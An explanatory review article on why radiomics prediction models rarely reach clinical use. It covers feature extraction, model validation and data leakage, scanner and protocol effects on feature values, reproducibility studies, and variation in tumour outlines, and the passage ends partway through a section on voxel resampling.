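# Why radiomics models rarely reach the clinic: reproducibility, harmonisation and interpretability

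## What a radiomics model is and how far it has got in clinics

In radiomics, software measures hundreds or thousands of properties of a marked part of a medical scan, usually a tumour, and a statistical model combines some of those measurements into a prediction about the patient. The premise is that scans contain information about tissue that nobody can see by eye. Radiomics developed in the early 2010s from older research on image texture, as Pozzi, D’Argenzio and colleagues recount in *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026), and most of the work concerns cancer. The scans may come from computed tomography (CT), which builds an image from X-rays; magnetic resonance imaging (MRI); ultrasound; or positron emission tomography (PET), which maps where a radioactive tracer collects in the body.

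Radiomics models can be diagnostic, prognostic or predictive. *Robust radiomics* (Avanzo, Soda and colleagues, 2026), a review of guidelines for the field, calls a model diagnostic if it detects a disease or a subtype, such as a tumour with a certain gene mutation. A prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event such as recurrence or death. Doctors call a model predictive if it identifies patients likely to respond to a particular treatment, though statisticians use the word more broadly.

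### From scan to prediction

A hypothetical 64-year-old man with a lung tumour has a CT scan before surgery. His doctors want to know how likely the cancer is to return within two years.

The scanner measures how strongly his chest absorbs X-rays from many angles, and a reconstruction program turns the measurements into a three-dimensional grid of small blocks, or voxels, each with one brightness value. On CT, this value is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a physical scale on which water is 0. Ordinary MRI has no such scale. Santinha, Pinto dos Santos and colleagues point out in *ESR Essentials* (2024), practice recommendations from European specialists in imaging informatics, that a tissue's brightness on MRI is meaningful only relative to the tissue around it. The slice thickness, X-ray dose and reconstruction setting that the hospital chooses also alter the grid.

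A radiologist then marks the tumour, either by outlining it slice by slice or by correcting an outline that software has generated. This step is called segmentation, and the voxels inside the outline are the region of interest. According to Avanzo and colleagues, the field has no agreed radiomics-specific rule for outlining tumours, so each team decides whether, for example, to include the hazy rim of a lung tumour.

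Image processing puts the marked scan into a standard form. One scanner may produce slices 1 mm thick and another 5 mm, so software resamples the scans to a common voxel size. It also sorts the brightness values into a limited number of bins, which is called discretisation. If the values in the man's tumour span 400 HU and each bin covers 25 HU, the tumour has 16 brightness levels. Some teams fix the number of bins instead of their width. Santinha and colleagues advise a width that yields between 16 and 128 bins, but acknowledge that no clear guideline exists. Many teams also apply filters that bring out edges or patterns of a certain coarseness, producing extra versions of the scan.

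Now a program computes the radiomic features. They fall into four broad families:

- **Shape features** describe the outline alone, for example the tumour's volume, its longest diameter and how close it comes to a sphere.
- **Intensity features** describe the brightness values without regard to where they lie: the average, the spread, the extremes. If somebody shuffled all the voxels inside the tumour, these numbers would stay the same.
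- **Texture features** would change with the shuffling, because they describe arrangement: how often a bright voxel sits beside a dark one, how long a run of equal brightness lasts, how large the uniform patches are.
- **Filtered-image features** repeat the intensity and texture calculations on each filtered version of the scan. They are the main reason why a feature list can run into the thousands.

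An international consortium, the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative, has standardised the definitions of 169 features, which it divides into 11 families. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, rate shape and intensity features as the most stable and the easiest to interpret, and features from filtered images as the least stable and the hardest to interpret. This rating seems more reliable for shape than for intensity, because Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, cite a review by Zhao that found intensity features are also particularly sensitive to how a hospital acquires its scans.

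When a model uses data from several hospitals, the patients' feature values differ partly because the machines differ. Researchers call this a batch effect, and they call any method that reduces it harmonisation. The best-known method for harmonising features is ComBat, a statistical method from genomics that aligns the mean and spread of each feature across hospitals or scanners. Researchers can also harmonise earlier, by adjusting the scanning protocol or the image itself.

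Most of the computed features are of no use to the final model, because many duplicate one another (a tumour with a large volume nearly always has a large surface) and many have no link to the outcome. Feature selection cuts the list, perhaps to ten. Some methods rank each feature separately by its association with the outcome, some compare models built on different subsets, and some drop features while fitting the model. The developers select the features once, using data from earlier patients. For the man with the lung tumour, the program looks up only the ten values that the model needs.

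Those ten values go into a classifier, a formula or algorithm that turns them into a score between 0 and 1. Common choices are logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. If his score is 0.7 and the developers have set the threshold for "high risk" at 0.5, the report to his doctors places him in the high-risk group.

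### Handcrafted and learned features

The features so far are all handcrafted, meaning that somebody wrote down a formula for each before looking at the data. *Decoding Radiomics*, a guide to the workflow, uses the name to distinguish them from features that a computer learns from the images. The usual tool for learning features is a convolutional neural network, which passes many small filters over a scan and adjusts them during training to improve its predictions. A handcrafted feature such as sphericity has the same definition in every study, but a learned feature has a meaning only within its own network, and often nobody can put that meaning into words.

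The review *Radiomics* describes handcrafted features as more transparent than learned ones and reliable in small studies, and learned features as stronger when there are many patients from many hospitals. But learned features come from the same scans and machines, and Missaoui and colleagues argue that each generation of methods has inherited the last one's core problems in a less transparent form.

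### How developers build and score a model

Suppose a team has scans of 200 past patients and knows whose cancer came back. It uses the data from 140 patients to select features and fit the classifier (the training data) and sets aside the other 60 patients as test data. Santinha and colleagues insist on splitting the data by patient rather than by scan. If one patient had a scan in each set, the model would be tested on a tumour already used to build it.

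The team can use cross-validation to choose among classifiers and settings. It divides the 140 training patients into five groups of 28, fits the model on four groups, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. The average of the five scores guides the choice. The team uses the 60 test patients only once, at the end. A team that tries twenty versions on them and reports the best has in effect used them for training, which Santinha and colleagues list as a common error.

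The usual measure of a model's performance is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the event above a random patient who did not. Suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients whose cancer returned, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two whose cancer did not. There are four ways to pair a patient from the first group with one from the second. The model ranks every pair correctly except one (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would leave it at 0.75, even though it would also halve each patient's predicted risk.

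Published AUCs vary widely, even among three of the studies that Missaoui and colleagues describe. Parmar and colleagues (2015) computed 440 features for 464 patients with lung cancer and tried 14 selection methods with 12 classifiers. Their best combination predicted survival with an AUC of about 0.66. Zheng and colleagues (2022) computed 2,874 features for 388 patients, more than seven features per patient, and separated benign from malignant tumours of the parotid gland with an AUC of 0.84. Shayesteh and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.96 for response to treatment in rectal cancer, from 53 patients. The tasks are too different to rank the methods by these results, as Missaoui and colleagues warn. It's also hard to put much trust in the 0.96, because with so few patients, a handful of them can change the AUC considerably.

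An AUC can also be too high because of data leakage, where information from the test patients reaches the model while the team is building it. For example, a team might rank 1,000 features by how well they separate the outcomes in all 200 patients, keep the best ten, and only then set 60 patients aside for testing. Because data from those 60 patients influenced the selection, the ten features will fit them partly by chance. Leakage also occurs, less visibly, if the team harmonises or rescales the features on all 200 patients before the split. It can happen without any bad intent. In experiments by Demircioğlu, cited by Pozzi and colleagues, one form of leakage produced impressive AUCs from random data.

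### The gap between papers and patients

In May 2026, a search for "radiomics" in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, returned about 19,000 records, two-thirds of them from 2023 or later. In March 2024 the count was around 10,800, according to *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for CLEAR (CLEAR-E3)*, a companion to a reporting checklist for the field.

Very little of this has reached patients. Pozzi and colleagues find almost no handcrafted signature, meaning a fixed combination of handcrafted features, in routine clinical use. They draw on *Radiomics Beyond the Hype* (Horvat, Papanikolaou and Koh, 2024), which found fewer than 20 published radiomics studies in cancer that had used data from clinical trials. None of these studies had used a model prospectively, on new patients as they came in, to support decisions. Avanzo and colleagues still described the situation in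 the same terms in January 2026.

The count of papers exaggerates the number of unused models because the search matches the word anywhere in a record, including in reviews, guidelines and work on neural networks. Some models are also too recent, as one published in 2024 has hardly had time to go through a trial. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge in the June preprint of *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026) that new imaging measures are always slow and expensive to bring into practice, and that for some outcomes radiomics adds very little to what doctors can already predict. But the field is well into its second decade, so its early models have had time to go through trials.

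Other kinds of AI have meanwhile become common in radiology. Radiology Business' *Dozens of new AI-powered devices make FDA's list of approvals* reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices in December 2025, of which 1,039 were radiology tools. For Europe, *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine* reports 213 approved products and describes detection tools as the most widely implemented kind.

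Surveys suggest that radiology AI is widely used as well as approved. Three-quarters of radiology departments in the UK now use AI, up from 69% in 2024, and 58% use it to help find features of interest on scans, according to a Royal College of Radiologists census covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. In the United States, about 47% of 215 breast-imaging specialists surveyed had adopted AI for detecting cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. Wide use doesn't prove much benefit. Drafting reports is the task for which departments most often say AI reduces their workload, but only 24% of users say this, according to the Royal College of Radiologists.

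The comparison is also a little unfair to radiomics. Pozzi and colleagues note that the approved deep-learning tools, which use neural networks with many layers, mostly detect, triage or measure, whereas handcrafted signatures mostly forecast an outcome or a response to treatment. A radiologist can check a suspected bleed against the scan within minutes but must wait months or years to check a forecast of recurrence.

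The size of the gap depends on what counts as radiomics. *Principles of artificial intelligence in radiooncology* distinguishes the conventional meaning, in which a conventional classifier uses predefined features, from a broader one that includes deep learning. The *Joint EANM/SNMMI guideline on radiomics in nuclear medicine* also recognises both. Under the broader meaning, regulators have authorised some products that make forecasts from images. For example, the FDA has authorised Clairity Breast, AI-based software that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a screening mammogram, according to AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*.

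Under a still looser definition, radiomics would already be in routine use. Doctors have long used the longest diameter of a tumour to judge response to treatment, and tracer uptake on PET to judge how active a tumour is. Both are single numbers computed from a scan, and would count as shape and intensity features. Some approved products are also borderline cases. *Radiomics as a personalized medicine tool in lung cancer* reports that QuantX, for breast MRI, was the first product with radiomics capabilities to win approval, from the FDA in 2017, and that TexRAD Lung, a texture-analysis product, obtained European approval soon afterwards. Signatures that combine many handcrafted features, however, are almost entirely absent from routine care, and they are what most of the field's own guidelines and audits address.

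### Where a prediction can fail

If the man with the lung tumour had gone to another hospital in the same week, a different scanner, or thicker slices on the same model of scanner, would have given different feature values for the unchanged tumour. Another radiologist might have drawn a wider outline, and another program might have binned the brightness values differently. Harmonisation could remove part of the difference, provided the new hospital had enough comparable patients to estimate the correction.

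Even if all the measurements had agreed, the model could still be wrong if its developers had too few patients for so many features or let test data leak into training. If his doctors asked why the score is 0.7, an inspection tool could show which features raised it, but those features may have nothing to do with why the cancer returns. The score could also change from one month to the next if a software update altered a processing step and nobody noticed.

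Only a test at hospitals that had no part in building the model can show whether the ranking and the predicted risks are accurate there, and whether they improve on a forecast based on the man's age and cancer stage. The doctors would then need a decision that depends on the prediction, such as whether to offer him chemotherapy after surgery. Before they could use the model routinely, a manufacturer would have to turn it into a product and take legal responsibility for its safety.

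## How scanners and scan settings change feature values

A voxel's brightness depends on both the tissue and how the hospital made the image. Some changes of scanner or settings barely affect radiomic features, while others alter most of them.

### Why the same tissue gives different numbers

At a lower dose, fewer X-ray photons reach a CT scanner's detector, so chance has a larger effect on each measurement and voxels of identical tissue differ more in brightness. This random variation, called noise, hardly affects a tumour's average brightness because the errors mostly cancel, but it breaks up uniform patches, which changes texture features.

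Slice thickness determines how much tissue each voxel averages. A 5 mm slice blends a small bright spot with its duller surroundings, whereas a 1 mm slice may show the spot on its own. Thick slices therefore smooth the texture. They also leave fewer voxels inside the tumour and make its outline coarser.

The reconstruction kernel is a filter in the program that turns X-ray measurements into an image. A sharp kernel, which hospitals often use for lungs, keeps fine edges but also noise, while a smooth kernel suppresses both. Newer programs remove noise by repeated calculation or with a neural network, and each manufacturer has its own version.

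Scanners also differ in their detectors. A conventional CT detector converts X-rays into visible light and measures the total energy that arrives. A photon-counting detector turns each photon directly into an electrical pulse, which removes electronic background noise and gives a finer image, as Zhu, Dong and colleagues explain in *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems* (2024). Dual-energy scanners measure the patient with two X-ray energies, and software combines the results into an image that resembles one taken with a single-energy beam. Manufacturers do this in several ways.

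Brightness on ordinary MRI has no unit and depends on the magnet, the receiving coil, the timing of the radio pulses and a scaling factor that the manufacturer chooses. The same muscle could have a value of 300 on one scanner and 900 on another. Teams usually normalise the images before calculating features, for example by dividing every value by the brightness of a reference tissue. Some MRI maps do have a physical unit, such as maps of the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), which measures how freely water moves through tissue.

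### How researchers measure agreement

Repeatability is agreement between measurements taken under the same conditions, such as two scans made a few minutes apart on one scanner with the same settings. Reproducibility is agreement under changed conditions, such as another scanner or a different slice thickness.

Ordinary correlation is a poor measure of either, because it ignores any constant difference between two sets of values. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) takes the difference into account. For a feature measured on scanners A and B,

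CCC = 2 r s_A s_B / [ s_A² + s_B² + (m_A − m_B)² ]

where r is the correlation, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations, and m_A and m_B are the means.

Suppose every patient's value for a texture feature is 3 higher on scanner B than on scanner A, with means of 8 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1 on each scanner. The correlation is 1, but the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 2 / (1 + 1 + 9), or about 0.18. The low CCC reflects a real problem, because a model that labelled patients high-risk whenever this feature exceeded 5 would label about half of them high-risk on scanner A and, if the values are normally distributed, 99.9% of them on scanner B.

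The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of all the variation in a set of measurements that comes from real differences between the patients or objects:

ICC = variance between subjects / (variance between subjects + unwanted variance)

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen describe several versions of the ICC in *Intraclass correlation* (2019). The "consistency" version ignores a constant shift between scanners, while the "absolute agreement" version counts it as unwanted variance. In the example above, the consistency ICC would be 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC would be 2/11, the same as the CCC. If a paper doesn't name the version it used, readers can't tell whether its ICC accounts for such a shift.

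The ICC also depends on how varied the scanned objects are. Suppose a scanner measures a feature with an error variance of 1. If it scans materials as different as foam and wood, and the variance between them is 19, the ICC is 19/20, or 0.95. If it scans patients with similar tumours, and the variance between them is only 1, the ICC falls to 0.5, although the scanner's error is unchanged. The CCC has the same weakness, because a given difference in means lowers it less when the values are widely spread.

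In *Evaluating consistency of radiomic features derived from CT images* (2026), Tu, Choi and colleagues report an extreme case of this. They scanned a block of lung-like foam containing a vial of water on eight CT scanners, all from one manufacturer, at six Canadian cancer centres. About a third of the features varied by more than 20% between scanners, judged by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), yet the ICC was close to perfect, at 0.998 for the water and 0.957 for the foam. Each calculation included only one object, so the ICC seems to have compared the 61 features with one another. Their typical values ran from about 0.1 to the order of a million, so even large disagreements between scanners would barely lower the ICC.

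### Experiments with phantoms

A phantom is a test object made of known materials that researchers can scan repeatedly without exposing anyone to radiation. Zhu and colleagues built one with 28 materials, including rice, salt, sand, cat litter, sponges and five kinds of wood. They scanned it on one photon-counting and four dual-energy CT systems, at three doses, twice at each dose. They kept the slice thickness and voxel size the same and matched the other settings as closely as the machines allowed. They placed a circular region at the same spot in each material and computed 93 intensity and texture features.

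The features were very stable on any one scanner. 97.1% of them were repeatable between back-to-back scans, and the mean ICC between doses was 0.945. Between scanners at the same dose, the mean ICC was 0.157. No feature reached 0.90 for any pair of scanners, and about 93% fell below 0.50. Scanners from the same manufacturer didn't necessarily agree better, as the two Siemens scanners agreed with each other much less (about 0.1) than one of them did with the GE scanner (about 0.5). Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how the systems acquire and combine two energies, but the manufacturers' kernels and noise-reduction programs also differed, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

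In *Robustness of radiomics within photon-counting detector CT* (2025), Zhang, Lu and colleagues scanned almost the same phantom on a photon-counting system, changing one setting at a time to find out which settings affect feature values within a single scanner. The table gives the mean ICC between each changed scan and the reference scan, and the median coefficient of variation.

| Change from the reference scan | Mean ICC | Median variation |
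|---|---|---|
| Phantom repositioned, same settings | 0.953 | 11.0% |
| Tube voltage 140 kV instead of 120 | 0.943 | 11.2% |
| Half the dose | 0.932 | 11.4% |
| One-twentieth of the dose | 0.758 | 16.7% |
| Sharper kernel (Qr48 instead of Qr40) | 0.909 | 15.1% |
| Noise reduction off instead of at full strength | 0.910 | 13.5% |
| High-pitch (very fast) scan | 0.417 | 22.6% |
| Slices of 0.4 mm instead of 1.0 mm | 0.381 | 22.0% |

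The two changes at the bottom of the table both altered the voxel size. Thinner slices do so directly, and the high-pitch scan had a narrower field of view and therefore smaller pixels. Many radiomics pipelines resample images to a common voxel size, but Zhang and colleagues did not, so the loss in practice would probably be smaller. The result for kernels is only partly reassuring, because the three they compared are much more alike than a lung kernel and a soft-tissue kernel.

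The lowest ICCs in both experiments may also exaggerate the problem for a statistical reason. One of the 93 features is average brightness. Hospitals calibrate CT scanners to the same physical scale, so any two should agree closely on the average brightness of materials as different as sponge and salt, and thinner slices should barely change it. Yet no feature reached an ICC of 0.90 in either comparison. This would make sense if the calculations compared neighbouring slices of one material, which hardly differ, instead of comparing the 28 materials. The coefficient of variation avoids this problem. By that measure, changing the slice thickness had a milder effect than the ICCs suggest, producing about double the variation of repositioning alone. The differences between scanners were still large, with only 6.5% of features varying by less than 10%.

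A phantom can also make features look less stable than they are if its parts are too alike. Jha, Mithun and colleagues, in *Repeatability and reproducibility study of radiomic features* (2021), computed 1,080 features from a phantom with uniform spheres and from patients with lung cancer. In repeat scans, 45% of the features had an ICC of at least 0.9 on the phantom, compared with 82% in patients. Breathing should make patients' scans less repeatable, so the phantom's lower figure probably arose because its spheres differed so little that even small errors lowered the ICC. Between three scanners, only 14% of the features reached 0.9 on the phantom.

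MRI features can also be repeatable on one scanner without being reproducible across scanners. *Multi-institutional MRI-based radiomic pilot study to measure the variations between scanner vendors* (2026) repeated each scan ten times and identified features that varied by less than 10% on a given scanner. Most of these features still differed significantly between scanners.

Phantoms leave out much of what happens in a patient, including breathing and the blood flow that carries contrast agent, which many patients receive before a scan. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier studies of patients confirmed that features agree poorly between dual-energy scanners, but the features that were reproducible in patients differed from those that were reproducible in phantoms. A team therefore can't rely on a phantom to identify which features will be reproducible in patients. Phantoms also have no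 diagnosis, so they can't show whether a feature distinguishes benign from malignant tumours. If a feature differs by 20% between scanners but by 300% between the two types of tumour, a model may work well despite the scanner differences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule this out.

### Experiments with patients

Repeat scans of patients are scarce because each extra CT scan means more radiation. The best-known public collection, RIDER Lung, contains same-day repeat CT scans of 31 people with lung cancer. *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* (2021) notes that even on the same day, a patient lies in a slightly different position, holds their breath differently, and has organs that move. The review also notes that the RIDER scans have 1.25 mm slices and a lung kernel, which most clinical studies do not use. Jha and colleagues'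 figure of 82% comes from this collection, so it may not apply to a typical hospital's scans.

To test many settings without many scans, Meyer, Ronald and colleagues produced 28 versions of each patient's scan for *Reproducibility of CT Radiomic Features within the Same Patient* (2019), varying the dose, slice thickness, kernel and noise reduction. The study covered 78 patients with 151 liver tumours. Only 12 of 106 features were reproducible under every variation. When slice thickness alone changed, 13 were reproducible, so this one setting accounted for nearly all of the loss. Features had to reach an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, and more would have passed under a more lenient threshold. The finding about slice thickness agrees with the phantom results and extends them to real tissue.

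Jha and colleagues also compared scans with 2 mm and 5 mm slices in patients, and 47% of the features reached an ICC of 0.9. Only 14% reached 0.9 when they compared scans with and without contrast agent, but those scans also differed in X-ray tube current.

The effect of dose is less clear. In *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on CT radiomics reproducibility* (2026), Zhu, Wei and colleagues scanned 94 patients with lung nodules at a standard dose and again, 4.9 seconds later, at about a sixth of that dose. The lower dose raised noise from 26 to 42 HU with the simplest reconstruction method, but the mean CCC between doses was still 0.92 to 0.93, depending on the method. Shape and intensity features averaged about 0.98 and texture features about 0.90, but features computed after a wavelet filter, which separates coarse from fine patterns, averaged less than 0.75. Features from larger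 nodules were more stable.

An earlier study of lung nodules by Bartholomeus and colleagues seems to contradict this. According to the European Society of Radiology's *Robustness of pulmonary nodule radiomic features on CT*, they found that dose strongly influences the vast majority of common features, with shape features the main exception. Part of the disagreement may be about how stable a feature must be to count as robust. Of the unfiltered features in the 2026 study, more than four-fifths had a CCC of at least 0.85, but fewer than a third reached 0.99.

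The choice of statistic can matter as much as the choice of cut-off. In *Intraindividual reproducibility of myocardial radiomic features* (2024), Tremamunno, Varga-Szemes and colleagues scanned the hearts of 18 patients on a conventional and a photon-counting CT scanner within 30 days. For the most closely matched image types, 96% of the 110 features showed no significant difference in their average between the scanners, and the researchers called these features stable. However, the median ICC was only 0.50. The group averages agreed but individual patients' values did not, which is the reverse of the example with means of 5 and 8. A model that makes predictions for individuals needs the individual values to agree. With only 18 patients, a test would also miss many real differences in the averages. But heart muscle may vary little from one patient to the next, which would lower the ICC.

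In *Reproducibility of MRI Radiomics Measurements in Men with Prostate Cancer* (2026), Sharma, Al-Mubarak and colleagues studied 47 men with stable, low-risk prostate cancer who had two MRI scans about a year apart. On T2-weighted images, the standard anatomical kind, 77.6% of tumour features had an ICC of at least 0.5 when both scans came from the same type of scanner, compared with 56.4% when the type changed. The researchers found no significant difference between the two situations and took this as a sign of robustness, but only ten men had changed scanner type, too few to show that the change is harmless. The prostate itself could also have changed between scans.

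On ADC maps, only about a quarter of the tumour features reached 0.5, whether or not the scanner type changed. So measuring in physical units does not by itself make texture stable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the cause is the coarse resolution of diffusion images and patient movement during the scan.

### Whether to discard unstable features

The usual advice is to measure each feature's stability first and build the model only from the stable ones. Zhao, Tan and colleagues wrote in *Reproducibility of radiomics for deciphering tumor phenotype with imaging* (2016) that features "must be reproducible to qualify as biomarkers for clinical care". One good reason is that a model that learns a threshold on one scanner will misclassify patients on another if the feature shifts. An unstable feature also adds noise to the training data, and with many features and few patients, some of that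 noise will match the outcome by chance. If a feature changes by 30% between two scans of the same tumour, it also can't reveal a real change of 10%.

In *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics* (2025), Demircioğlu disputes the principle that features should be discarded if they are not reproducible. In one example, someone checks the living room, bedroom and kitchen of a house for an elephant. Each room is a feature, with the value 1 if the elephant is there and 0 if not. If the elephant has moved by a second visit, any of the values may change, and a test of reproducibility would reject all three features. Yet the rule "there is an elephant if any room contains one" is right every time. In a medical example, the area of a tumour on any single slice can change a lot if the patient shifts slightly, but the areas of all the slices still add up to the tumour's volume.

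The elephant example shows that a feature can be unreproducible alone but useful in combination. The errors cancel because an elephant that leaves the kitchen turns up in another room. Errors from slight changes in a patient's position can cancel in the same way. Errors from a new scanner often won't, because the scanner may raise several related texture features at once, and adding those features together then doesn't reduce the error. How much the example matters for radiomics therefore depends on which kind of error is more common, which can only be determined from data.

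Demircioğlu used four public datasets, two of CT and two of MRI, with between 70 and 238 patients each. He computed 1,015 features from a slice 3 mm above the middle of each tumour and from another 3 mm below it, using the second slice in place of a second scan. He counted a feature as reproducible if the CCC between its values in the two slices exceeded a cut-off. He then trained models on all the features, on the reproducible ones and on the rest, and compared their AUCs on test patients. He repeated this with 100 random splits of the patients for each cut-off between 0.6 and 0.95.

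Only one of the four datasets, of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, supported the usual advice to discard non-reproducible features. There, the reproducible features gave the best models and the non-reproducible ones the worst. The non-reproducible features did better than the reproducible ones in soft-tissue tumours, especially with a cut-off near 0.75, and in gastrointestinal tumours with cut-offs up to about 0.92. In fatty tumours, the non-reproducible features did worst, but discarding them gave no improvement over keeping all the features.

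These results weaken the claim that a predictive feature has to be reproducible. They don't show much about what happens at a different hospital, because both slices came from the same scan, with the same scanner and settings, and the test patients came from the same datasets as the training patients. A tumour also differs from one slice to another, so some features may have failed the reproducibility test because they described the anatomy correctly. Demircioğlu says it is unclear whether the results hold for external data, and he makes no firm recommendation for or against discarding features that fail. He does object to the usual advice on practical grounds, because the CCC varied widely in small samples in a simulation. He warns that a study with fewer than 50 cases may sort features unreliably, and RIDER Lung has 31 patients.

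In *Reproducible Radiomics Features from Multi‐MRI‐Scanner Test–Retest‐Study* (2024), Wennmann, Rotkopf and colleagues tested whether models predict better when they use only reproducible features, which the previous experiment did not do. Their models used MRI to estimate the percentage of plasma cells in a patient's bone marrow. These cells multiply in myeloma, a blood cancer. In an earlier study, the group had rescanned patients on the same scanner, with a second protocol, on another scanner and on one with a stronger magnet. Only 31 of 258 features had an ICC of at least 0.8 in every comparison. For the new study, the group trained three types of model on 117 scans from one centre, using either all 258 features or only those 31. They then tested the models on 42 other scans from that centre and 143 from seven other centres. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual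 percentages.

| Model | Features | Same centre | Other centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | All 258 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| Linear regression | 31 reproducible | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Support vector regression | All 258 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Support vector regression | 31 reproducible | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Random forest | All 258 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Random forest | 31 reproducible | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Consistent with the usual advice, every model lost less accuracy at the other centres when it used only reproducible features. For support vector regression, which fits a curve to all the features at once, the gain was large and statistically significant. The random forest lost so much accuracy at its own centre that it was also worse elsewhere, though the drop from 0.44 to 0.33 could be due to chance (P = 0.29). The best result with reproducible features (0.43) was practically the same as the best result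 with all features (0.44).

The smaller number of features does not explain the random forest's loss. When LASSO, a standard selection method, picked 31 features for their link to the outcome, the random forest reached 0.42 at the other centres. Nineteen of those features described texture, compared with 6 of the 31 reproducible ones. Wennmann and colleagues conclude that a feature needs a good balance of information and stability.

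The test covered only one task in one group of diseases, and it did not clearly favour either side. The scanners in the earlier study all came from one manufacturer, but those at the other centres came from three, so some of the 31 features may not have been reproducible there. Few of the external scans were made with the stronger type of magnet. The team had also normalised every image to the brightness of a muscle, which may have removed some of the shifts that would otherwise have harmed the model that used all the features.

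On this evidence, a team would do better to build the model with and without the features below a fixed ICC, and compare the two versions on patients from other hospitals, than to discard those features routinely. The case for discarding is stronger for models that perform poorly with many features, such as the linear regression here, and for features that shift in one direction when the scanner changes. Some of those shifts can be corrected instead, for example with ComBat. It would also help to scan the same patients on two scanners and compare the model's final scores, because a doctor would act on the score, and it can be stable even when the features behind it are not. Neither Demircioğlu nor Wennmann and colleagues made this comparison.

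## How tumour outlines, image processing and software change feature values

Two teams can compute different feature values from the same scan if they outline the tumour differently, resample the scan to different voxel sizes, use different brightness bins, apply different filters, or run programs with slightly different formulas. Unlike the choice of scanner, the people who build the model control these choices, and they can process one scan many times to find out how much each choice matters.

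### Drawing the outline

Many tumours have no sharp edge, so two radiologists rarely mark exactly the same voxels. The usual measure of overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the voxel counts of the two outlines. If each radiologist marks 100 voxels and they share 85, the coefficient is 170/200, or 0.85.

Differences in outlines affect small tumours most, because a larger share of their voxels lies at the edge. In a cube 5 voxels wide, 78% of the voxels are on the surface, compared with 27% in a cube 20 voxels wide.

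In *Inter-Observer Reproducibility of [18F]FDG PET/CT Radiomic Features in Primary Breast Carcinoma* (Mitoi, Mititelu and colleagues, 2026), two physicians outlined the breast tumours of 42 patients on PET. Both started from a region that software had marked with a brightness threshold and corrected it by hand, which probably made them agree more than if they had drawn freehand. The mean Dice coefficient was 0.78 for tumours under 5 cm³ and 0.90 for those over 50 cm³. Of the 107 features, 81 were very stable, with an ICC of at least 0.90. Tumour volume had an ICC of 0.978, but three maximum diameters and the length of the tumour's long axis had ICCs of only 0.10 to 0.25.

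Mitoi and colleagues note that a diameter depends on a few extreme points, so a few voxels at the edge can change it. This doesn't seem enough to explain such low ICCs. The voxels were about 3 mm wide and the tumours measured 8 to 100 mm, so an extra voxel or two at the rim would barely lower the ICC. Stray voxels some distance from the tumour are a likelier cause, because they could add centimetres to the diameter while hardly changing the volume. The readers deleted disconnected regions before making manual corrections, but apparently did not check for them again afterwards.

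Shape features did much better in a study of spinal tumours on MRI, *Development and validation of a multiparametric MRI-based radiomics nomogram*. On one type of image, the ICC between two radiologists was 0.94 for shape, 0.91 for intensity, 0.88 for texture and 0.86 for features from wavelet-filtered images. A feature's family is therefore a poor guide to whether its values will stay similar when a different radiologist reads the images.

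Features that measure change over time are less reproducible. In *Early Prediction of Volumetric Progression in Sellar–Parasellar Meningiomas Using Delta Radiomics*, two neuroradiologists outlined the brain tumours of 15 patients on MRI scans taken before radiosurgery and about six months after. Only 47 of 107 change features reached an ICC of 0.80, probably because each change includes errors from two outlines, while the real change in the tumour may be small. With 15 patients, the individual ICCs are imprecise.

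Software can draw the outline instead. In *Feasibility of automated AI-based contouring and stable radiomic feature assessment* (2026), Schmidt, Bajerski and colleagues compared AI and manual outlines of seven pelvic structures in 50 men with prostate cancer. The median CCC between features from the two kinds of outline was 0.93. Features from two physicians' manual outlines of the same ten men agreed more closely, at 0.99. The AI cut outlining time by over 90%, or by about 60% if a physician corrected its outlines.

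For the smallest structure, the penile bulb, the median CCC between the two physicians was 0.76 when they drew by hand and 0.89 when they corrected the AI's outline. Physicians who edit the same draft will tend to agree even where it is wrong, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the outlines were more accurate. Schmidt and colleagues studied whole organs, whereas a tumour inside an organ often has a vaguer edge.

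None of these results shows how much a change of reader affects the final prediction. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CT-based multi-station lymph-node radiomics for preoperative prediction of lymph node metastasis*. Their model predicts whether colorectal cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, and a second reader outlined 30 of their 183 cases again. Of 2,007 features, 93.5% had an ICC of at least 0.75, as did five of the six in the model. But the probabilities predicted from the two readers' outlines agreed poorly in absolute terms, even though they ranked the patients in nearly the same order.

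Good ranking with poor absolute agreement suggests that one reader's outlines gave consistently higher probabilities, or more extreme ones. The AUC would hardly change, but if a hospital classified everyone with a probability above 0.5 as high-risk, some patients' treatment would depend on who drew the outline. A team that tests only whether its features are stable between readers would miss this.

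### Resampling to a common voxel size

Texture features compare each voxel with its neighbours. If voxels are 0.7 mm wide and slices are 5 mm thick, a neighbour in the next slice is about seven times as far away as one in the same slice, but the standard formulas treat both alike. Many teams therefore resample the scan to cubic voxels, often 1 mm wide.

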